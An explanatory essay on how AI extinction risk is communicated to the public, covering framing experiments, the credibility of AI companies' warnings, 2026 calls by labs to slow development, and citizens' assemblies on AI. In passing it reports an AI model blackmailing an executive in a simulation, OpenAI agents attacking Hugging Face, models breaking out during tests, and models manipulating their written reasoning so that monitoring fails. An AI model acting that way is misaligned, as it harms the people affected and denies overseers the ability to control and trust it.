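*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 Britons. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in subject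 but not in quality of writing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

The extinction headlines raised readers' ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up a point. In the first experiment, they also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms. In the second experiment, however, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 lower on a ten-point scale, as critics had feared. This drop narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the many predictions they were testing, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment.

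People seem able to worry about both. Gilardi agrees in AlphaGalileo's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that public discourse "shouldn't be 'either-or'". But survey participants can rate two dangers highly without having to choose between them, whereas parliaments have limited time and research funders have limited money. Critics' concerns about governments and funders remain unresolved because, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the experiments don't show whether talk of extinction diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

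### Can a warning change what people believe?

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, for example by saying that a model "thinks", changes readers' opinions. They found that it made little or no difference. They also gave 97 Americans a packet of several pages, which they called "Doomsday". It contained extracts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper report on the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings after he left Google, and Anthropic's account of a simulation in which its model Claude tried to blackmail an executive.

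After reading the packet, people viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors of about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing, meaning the data fit a change in views that many times better than no change. The evidence was inconclusive on whether views changed about humans losing control of AI, which the packet warned about directly. Views on whether AI would replace human workers probably didn't change.

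Only the result on AI's effect on society is solid, because Hou and colleagues asked the same question about it before and after the reading. On safety testing and loss of control, they asked different questions before and after. If people tend to answer the later questions about testing more pessimistically, confidence would have appeared to fall whatever they had read. More than 700 other participants answered the same questions after reading neutral articles, but Hou and colleagues judged the Doomsday packet only by the change among its own readers.

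They had expected an alarming text to have some effect, partly because Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen had reported in 2025 that framing affects Americans' support for developing AI. Before ChatGPT, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues had found similar evidence in a nationally representative survey, reported in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*. People supported AI more after reading about it as social progress than as a Pandora's box. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference by themselves.

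Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, studied people who heard in person the argument that superhuman AI would kill us all. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made that argument at Harvard on 11 March 2026 in a 13-minute summary of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares asked attendees before and after the event how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

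Of about 180 people who attended, 89 answered both times. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, although 61% of them didn't change their answer. Those who knew least about the subject moved most (the table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it):

| Had heard about the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
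| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| At expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This is weak evidence about the public. There was no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title. Their median estimate before the talk was already around 50%, while AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. People who have just listened to a speaker may also give the answer he would like, even anonymously, and here the speaker helped to write the paper. People became more confident as they changed their estimates, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that they were really updating their beliefs, but an audience swayed only by a good speaker would become more confident too.

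The event shows that a blunt warning of extinction does not necessarily put off newcomers who are willing to hear it out. None of the attendees who had previously heard only a little about the subject left thinking the danger was smaller.

### The case against leading with extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues accept that AI could cause human extinction but argue that campaigners should start with AI's effects on jobs and children. In their view, governments will not regulate AI against the wishes of a rich industry unless voters demand it, and three years of prominent warnings about extinction have not produced that demand.

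Trippenbach and colleagues expect a message like the title of Soares's book to catch people's attention and then lose it, for three psychological reasons. People avoid thinking about their own deaths. They underestimate exponential growth, so a story in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. And they engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. The researchers admit that they are borrowing from general psychology and have no direct evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. The first reason, avoiding thoughts of death, is also hard to reconcile with the pooled research on fear appeals, which found no circumstances in which such appeals backfired.

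The evidence from Google searches is more suggestive. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked briefly, but searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when they rose amid news coverage of teenagers who had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots. However, one big news story can drive searches up for a few weeks, and people who search for an issue may not vote on it.

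Another experiment casts some doubt on the claim that catastrophe is too abstract to move people. In a study led by Tabi Ward, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about a danger from AI, such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition or the design of chemical weapons. Some versions described one victim, and others gave statistics. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that every story raised concern, but that those about a single victim raised it more. The most compelling story, about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was also the only single-victim story that had not come from the news. An imaginary catastrophe can evidently hold people's attention if it happens to a particular person, although one poisoning is much easier to picture than the end of humanity.

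In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The team had written three messages on each of six themes, all of similar length. Jobs ranked first and children second. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, inequality and mental health did worse, and extinction came last. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

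### What does it mean for a message to come last?

Trippenbach and colleagues used best-worst ranking, which market researchers call MaxDiff. Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages, drawn from a list of 18, and picked the most and least compelling in each set, so each message came up three or four times per person. In the simplest version of the method, a message gains a point whenever someone picks it as best and loses one whenever someone picks it as worst.

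The advantage is that people have to choose, as they do in polls that ask them to rank issues. The disadvantage is that the scores are purely relative. They always add up to zero, so some messages must score negative even if all of them work.

A hypothetical example shows what this can hide. Suppose 20 in 100 people would sign a petition on AI without seeing a message first. Researchers show each of three messages to a separate group of 100 people and count the signatures. They then ask another 100 people to pick the best and worst of the three.

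| Invented example | Signatures per 100 people | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 20 | – | – | – |
| Jobs | 32 | 50 | 15 | +35 |
| Children | 30 | 40 | 20 | +20 |
| Extinction | 26 | 10 | 65 | −55 |

The extinction message comes last by a wide margin, with a heavily negative score, but it still brings in six extra signatures. And if none of the messages affected signatures, one would still come first.

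The real test has the same limitation. It is reasonable evidence that a campaigner who can send only one message to the American public should not choose extinction. It doesn't show that warnings of extinction put people off, or that they fail to raise concern, which would contradict Hoes and Gilardi. People were also predicting what would move them, and may not be good at it. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues heard people express deep worry about jobs but rarely connect it with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain, and this casts some doubt on the theme that came first.

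Three messages are also a small sample of any theme. Mental health did badly mainly because of one message, in which someone said that AI had been a good therapist until it made them "doubt what's even real anymore". Without that message, the theme would have scored about zero. Other messages about extinction might also have scored higher.

AI that helped someone build a weapon of mass destruction could also cause a catastrophe, so the contrast between the test's results for weapons and extinction counts against opening with extinction more than against warning of catastrophic AI risk in general. People may find it easier to believe in a catastrophe when they can see how it would happen. Messages about weapons appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

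### A trial that measured action

In 2026, Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms of AI. It then measured how willing they were to act, including whether they would sign a real petition for AI regulation. More than a quarter signed. According to the lab's account in ZNetwork, the argument about environmental damage increased willingness to act the most of the 11 tested, and the argument about extinction increased it the least. On an index where the environment scored 100, job losses scored 58 and extinction 14.

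This result agrees with Trippenbach and colleagues' findings on extinction but not on jobs. Their American test did not include the environment, so jobs had less competition. The index is also relative, like a best-worst score, so a score of 14 does not measure how many more people acted than would have without reading anything.

The lab found that anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety. This may not mean that anger makes people act, because the lab assigned people to arguments, not emotions. People who were already inclined to campaign may have been quicker to anger.

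People who are angry about AI can do more about a data centre than about the risk of extinction, because local politicians can refuse a data centre planning permission. The ZNetwork article cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, compared with 53% for a nuclear power station. In Zeewolde, a Dutch town of about 22,000 people, residents and climate activists fought a data centre that Meta had proposed in 2021. The council approved it, but a party opposed to it then won the local elections, the Dutch Senate blocked the sale of state land that Meta needed, and the company gave up in July 2022.

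The lab had an interest in the subject, if not in this particular result. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding bid posted on the site Manifund, it proposed to look for messages that would turn concern about AI into campaigning. It listed the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent donors, and the ZNetwork article urges foundations to fund campaigns against data centres, as that fund already does. Random assignment limits how much these interests could have influenced the result, but the lab still chose the wording of each argument. It also acknowledged in the bid that messages that work in a survey may not work in practice.

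### Should campaigners lead with what works?

If extinction is the weakest of the messages, campaigners may do better to talk about something else, depending on what they want people to do.

Stopping a data centre may do nothing about catastrophic risk. Campaigners in Uruguay objected to a Google data centre that would have used two million gallons of drinking water a day during a shortage. Google made it smaller and dropped water cooling, and the project went ahead. That was a success for people who cared about water, but someone who had joined the campaign because they feared losing control of AI would have gained very little.

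Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that anger over chatbots and suicide could lead to laws that require companies to test models before release, submit to independent audits and pay for the harm they cause. Regulators could then apply the same laws to more dangerous systems. They compare this with how separate campaigns about air quality and wildlife grew into environmental policy. But they concede that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots. These laws also wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks nobody should build superhuman AI. It is hard to argue for such a ban on the basis of job losses without mentioning extinction.

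*How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, strongly disagrees with people who fear extinction but respects those who sincerely say so. It objects to organisations that survey the public to find whichever message will turn people against AI. The company has an interest in AI's popularity, but the objection deserves an answer. A campaigner who worries about both unemployment and extinction can honestly begin with unemployment, but one who cares only about extinction and talks about unemployment because it polls better is concealing the real reason. Concealment may also backfire, since the AI campaigners' research is already public. The American nuclear industry's advertising in Nevada collapsed after newspapers printed its plan.

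Plain warnings also have uses that average scores don't measure. Trippenbach and colleagues remark in a footnote that people in the AI safety community, themselves included, joined because of early warnings of mortal danger, and they take this as a sign of how unusual such people are. But a campaign needs a few very committed people as well as many mild supporters, and a message that doesn't move most of the public may still recruit those few. Politicians are a separate audience, and the campaign group ControlAI, which warns openly of extinction, has persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back safety measures.

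Some critics think it is dangerous to frighten people without giving them anything to do. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* discusses a violent attack whose perpetrator drew on writing about AI doom. It suggests that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of warning the public before building a broad coalition that could turn anxiety and anger into political action. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, condemned the attack. A single attacker is poor evidence of how millions of people will respond, but offering people a lawful way to act is still good advice.

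The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) likewise advises communicators to move away from stories of inevitable harm. The institute, an American research group, based its advice partly on survey experiments with 8,255 adults. It wants to build support for AI that reduces bias and serves the public, so its recommendations don't settle how to discuss extinction. The advice also concerns harm presented as inevitable, whereas even the title of Soares's book is conditional, beginning with "if".

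### When a warning comes with a real incident

All the experiments above took place before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. One argument against leading with extinction is that people have no experience to connect it with, and an incident like this weakens that argument.

The American research firm Engagious was testing messages at the time. It played scripts to separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial as they listened to show their reaction. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds. In the first, on 28 and 29 July, participants heard that people should take catastrophic risks seriously because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did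 not.

For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that dangers people had dismissed as conjecture in the first round now seemed real to them. Participants started mentioning *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, though the new script included an acknowledgement that the subject sounded like science fiction.

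The discussion groups were small, and Engagious gives no figures for the size of the effect. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, such as replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users did not believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. The attack may therefore not explain the whole effect. The finding is still plausible, because the attack had already happened, while people had to take the executives' predictions on trust.

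Engagious recommends that speakers begin with present problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then describe the Hugging Face attack, explain how AI might cause a catastrophe, and finish with specific remedies. This order lets speakers cover both everyday harms and extinction. It gives people a reason to listen before the frightening part and something to support after it. Nobody has yet compared it with other orders in a randomised experiment.

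In the first round, people supported all six policies Engagious described, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reporting and an emergency "kill switch". A campaigner who only wants public approval for such measures may therefore not need to convince anyone of the extinction risk. But approving of a policy in a discussion group takes much less effort than campaigning for it, and Engagious did not test whether anyone would campaign.

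Conservatives and liberals had different doubts about regulation. Conservatives distrusted bureaucracy, so they accepted specific rules more readily than "more regulation". Some liberals expected companies to flout the rules or officials to enforce them badly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some conservative men worried that the United States would restrain itself while China did not, and most of them wanted a binding international agreement.

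## Are AI companies believed when they warn about their own products?

Warnings from AI company heads did not convince Engagious' conservative listeners. These executives know more about AI than almost anyone, but they also make money from it, so listeners have to decide how much to trust their warnings.

### What makes a source believable

People judge a speaker partly by competence (whether they know the truth) and partly by motive (whether they would tell it). Michael Siegrist, Timothy Earle and Heinz Gutscher (2003) added shared values in *Test of a Trust and Confidence Model in the Applied Context of Electromagnetic Field (EMF) Risks*. In their model, people have *confidence* in an institution when its record leads them to expect good performance, and *trust* it when they think it shares their values. Trust also affects how people interpret the record, so they may blame bad luck for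 a mistake by a company they trust. Swiss survey answers about mobile phone radiation fitted the model, although a single survey cannot show whether trust or confidence came first.

Motive matters less when people speak against their own interest. In a 1966 experiment, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave people an argument that prosecutors should have either more or less power, and attributed it to either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for less power, but was very persuasive when he argued for more. Peters, Covello and McCallum (1997) found something similar in American communities' views of environmental risks. Companies gained most credibility when they seemed to care about people, which the public least expected of them.

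By this rule, a company that warns its product might kill everyone should be very believable. But a warning about AI also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful, which may attract investors, customers and ambitious engineers. The company may therefore benefit from a statement that seems to go against its interests.

Suppose a listener thinks there is an even chance that an executive privately believes in the danger, and suppose that executives who believe in it would warn the public 90% of the time. How much the listener should infer from a warning depends on how often executives who don't believe in the danger would also give one.

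| If warnings... | Non-believers who would warn | Chance that an executive who warns believes it |
|---|---|---|
| only lose the company sales | 10% | 90% |
| also attract investors | 60% | 60% |

In the second case, the warning raises the listener's confidence that the executive is sincere only from 50% to 60%. Even a sincere executive can be wrong about whether a danger exists, or exaggerate a real one.

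An AI company's admission that its safety tools are getting worse is harder to explain as advertising than a claim that its model could take over the internet, which flatters the company. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made such an admission in *An Alien Mind* (2026). OpenAI checks its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write out before they answer. Pachocki wrote that the company could rely on this less and less, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down.

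### Whom do people trust on AI?

In surveys from the second half of 2024, most Americans and most AI experts had little or no confidence in either AI companies or the government (Pew Research Center, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

| Little or no confidence in | US public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |
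| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 62% | 53% |

In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% in the United States. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute found that 72% of Britons would feel more comfortable with AI if laws regulated it, up from 62% in 2023.

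Independent scientists are the most likely to be believed. Britons trust university scientists more than those in industry or government, as the Royal Society's figures showed. In *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025), a Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 72% of Americans wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety, a larger share than wanted the government or the companies to do it.

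None of these questions covered whom people believe about catastrophe. Trusting a company to behave well is different from believing its warnings. Slovic noted that people tend to believe sources of bad news, so someone who thinks AI companies are reckless might find a warning from one especially alarming. But the figures suggest that a lab would be more convincing if a university scientist with no stake in it could confirm what it said.

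### How the labs' position moved in 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), described the dangers of AI at length but told readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant treating doom as inevitable or thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. Anthropic later called for the option to pause development. Within days, Pachocki and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an international organisation that could slow development "when needed", The Decoder reported.

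Employees then appealed directly to the government, joined by some of their companies' leaders. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from July, had 1,171 signatories from frontier AI companies at one count and later passed 1,300. Pachocki and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, both signed. The signatories argued that AI might soon automate AI research, and that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible. This was a more modest request than a slowdown itself, though people often describe the statement as a call for one.

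After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). On 6 September Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at top speed for much longer. *Alignment* means getting an AI system to try to do the right thing by human standards. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards were in place across the industry.

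Days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). He thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were racing anyway because they believed no rival would be as careful.

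Researchers had resigned with such warnings before, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, points out that this time two current Anthropic employees publicly backed much of what the departing researcher had written. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned.

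On 12 September Amodei called for slower AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind: AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage had they been more capable. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments try to coordinate with authoritarian states. He said Anthropic would give evaluators this access whatever its rivals did.

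The "pacing" Dario Amodei proposed would let training continue but give companies time to make each model safe and evaluators time to check it. Altman agreed within hours and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, wrote "Dario is right". Berkowitz (2026) mentions in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres.

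On 29 September six AI companies signed an accord at the White House. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

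In November, Amodei (2026) used *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to call for legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. The legislation would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole.

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved, and a lab would have to prove that its safeguards worked before crossing each one. They reasoned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond human understanding. According to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for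 Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, they wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future.

In less than a year, the heads of two leading labs went from describing the danger to asking for limits on themselves, while both companies kept building models. OpenAI told reporters in September that on 28 August, after the Hugging Face attack and nine days before Pachocki's essay, it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

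### Are the warnings marketing?

Quartz described Amodei's January essay as a warning "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. The sale, on 19 November, raised about $81 billion.

But some people with nothing to sell share these warnings, which they would not do if the warnings were only marketing. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. Coxon gave up a job at one of the world's most valuable companies to criticise it. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence would be poor marketing. Amodei was working on AI safety in 2016, years before Anthropic existed.

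A warning can be both sincere and useful to the company. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei means what he writes, but that his concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Karpf's evidence is that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic's defence is that a careful company has more influence on its competitors if it is ahead. That may be true, but it would justify almost any commercial decision, so outsiders can't use it to tell a careful company from an ambitious one.

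### Do they serve to capture regulation?

*Regulatory capture* happens when an industry, or one company in it, gets rules written for its own benefit. Safety rules can favor large companies without anyone intending it. A large company can spread the cost of audits and lawyers over billions in revenue, while the same cost might bankrupt a start-up.

In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he thought were damaging start-ups. Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the California safety law it had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

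The exemption is a good answer for small companies. It does not help a large rival that is behind, or developers who release their models for anyone to download and so cannot recall one that a regulator later finds unsafe. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya made this complaint in September, accusing Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

Unlike Sacks, Karpf thinks Anthropic wants too little regulation, and of a kind that suits it, because it asks the government to require tests the company already carries out. This charge fits Anthropic's earlier proposals better than its later ones. On the day of Amodei's September essay, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called for a national law that could block the most advanced models if they prove unsafe. Anthropic has one of the most advanced models, so it has a lot to lose from such a law. But Heck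 also wanted the government to stop the sale of the best chips to China, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

### Do they make the labs look indispensable?

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, argues that executives who describe superintelligence as both dangerous and on its way cast themselves as "humanity's reluctant guardians". In his view, the public then debates how they should build it and forgets to ask whether they should. He also thinks such talk draws attention away from existing harms, such as the surveillance of warehouse workers.

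Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are evidence against the last point, at least for public opinion. The companies' own statements give more support to the rest. In his November essay Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states would get there first. Pachocki writes that OpenAI pursues self-improving AI because it sees no other way to remain at the frontier. Both companies treat the race as a given, although they are a large part of it.

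Pachocki also writes that "we all need to make a conscious choice on how to proceed", so he is not claiming inevitability. In December 2025, O'Sullivan could say that the guardian's role conveniently required minimal regulation. That is harder to say of companies that have since asked for legal limits on how fast they may proceed.

### Is a public call to slow down collusion?

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. If car makers agreed to delay better engines, drivers would pay for worse cars and the makers would save money on research. A joint slowdown in AI could look much the same to customers.

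On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers will probably need more evidence than these statements, because American courts do not usually treat similar behaviour by competitors as proof of an agreement. However, a competitor's post saying "I agree with Dario" may help their case.

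Amodei wrote in September that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, and he asked for a narrow antitrust exemption for talks about safety. Altman thought safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

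The lawsuit makes it harder for the companies to slow down voluntarily. If one slows down alone, it falls behind the others, and if they slow down together, their customers may sue. A government order for all of them to slow down would remove both problems, so even a selfish company has some reason to ask for regulation.

### What the industry spends on elections

Political donations show what people in the industry are willing to pay for. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. According to Transformer, its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the AI company Perplexity and Greg Brockman, and it aims to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and oppose those who are not. Its first declared target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a safety law for frontier models.

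Anthropic has funded the other side. In February 2026 it announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action (not the Public First that conducts polls), a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The gift was about a fifth of Leading the Future's initial funding.

Brockman has therefore both signed OpenAI's call for limits on superintelligence and backed a fund that has campaigned against a sponsor of AI safety legislation. The two can be reconciled if he wants one national or international standard instead of many state laws. But a voter who knew of both would have good reason to wait and see which laws he supports. Anthropic's gift is more consistent with its warnings, though Sacks could call it an investment in regulatory capture.

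### How could an outsider tell?

Actions that an insincere company would be unlikely to take are better evidence of sincerity than essays. The listener described earlier gave an executive a 60% chance of believing in the danger. If 40% of executives who believe in it would delay a profitable product, but only 5% of those who don't would, then seeing this executive delay one should raise the listener's estimate to about 92%.

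The labs have made some sacrifices. OpenAI paused parts of its development, and in August it announced that it would slow work on its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. Both companies stopped some tests after their models broke out. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but outsiders can't easily check what it would otherwise have earned. But The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Anthropic has removed a pledge to halt development if it fails to control the risks. Amodei still writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, which is weaker than the old pledge because it depends on Anthropic's own judgment.

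Support for a joint slowdown is weaker evidence of a company's concern about safety than it seems. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If so, a company that cared only about profit might support it too, especially if it was in the lead.

Outside access would let people check what they now have to take on trust, but much depends on who sends the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sit inside some banks. Karpf answers that the government requires those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. He asks who would pay the evaluators at Anthropic, where he has seen entry-level jobs advertised at around $400,000. He argues that if they earn a fifth as much as the staff beside them, they will end up applying for jobs there, and if the labs' own funders match staff salaries, the evaluators will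 hardly be independent. He thinks the result would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

Landemore and Tang (2026) argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that evaluators cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government, if the labs bring them in and set the limits they judge against. The paper proposes that a citizens' assembly independent of both labs and governments help to set the pace. Karpf's objection is strong against a purely voluntary scheme, but Amodei had also called on governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory for other frontier companies, and in November he included them in his outline for a law. Anthropic says it has since begun working with some embedded evaluators. What they publish, and whether Anthropic keeps them on after a critical report, will be better evidence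 than the promise.

The most demanding test is whether a company supports binding rules that would hurt it. Anthropic's proposed speed limits on self-improving AI would do that, as would Pachocki's "widely mandated safety bars" if a government agency enforced them. The White House accord would not, because a company can ignore it.

Companies that agree on limits must also agree on how to measure them. Pachocki suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. On 4 December Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate, but he argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He may well be right, but he works for OpenAI's main competitor, and most people who read the exchange can't tell whether the disagreement is technical or commercial.

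## What have citizens' panels on AI done, and could they take on catastrophic risk?

Anyone can have a view on how much danger is worth accepting for better AI, even though few people can tell whether perplexity is a good measure of an AI system. Citizens' panels exist to work out such views. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) announces a case book of more than 80 public discussions of AI from the past five years, with over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries.

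### Panels run by universities and governments

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent two weekends discussing AI at EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses and 734 people answered a questionnaire. Of these, 177 were willing to take part for four days, which is about one in forty of those invited. The organisers drew the members from these volunteers in a lottery weighted by age, sex, education and politics. Graduates made up 44% of everyone who answered and 49% of the volunteers, but 38% of the final group.

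The organisers set no narrow question. Participants heard from experts and two members of parliament, sorted their concerns into eight groups, cut these to five, and agreed on 20 proposals. The proposals included a federal office for AI, a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, and an independent body to check that AI is used ethically. The EPFL AI Center and a foundation, Stiftung Mercator Schweiz, paid for the assembly. The final report presents the proposals as a basis for further debate and mentions no government commitment to act on them.

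On average, members left with a more favourable view of AI. The main speaker, Marcel Salathé, worked for the centre that organised the event, which may have influenced their views. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 on a scale that went up to 11, but they could not easily have noticed if an argument had been left out.

In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents met over three weekends to advise the county government on its use of AI. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. The county had invited the advice, which should make it harder to ignore, but it is too early to say what officials will do with it.

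The University of Edinburgh held a one-day "stakeholder assembly" in spring 2026. Its 99 participants came from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public, so it was not a mini-public. They called for a legal requirement that private companies using Scottish health data benefit the public, and for new data centres to set up trusts for local communities. The university's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports that they also urged the UK government to create a standing citizens' assembly on AI.

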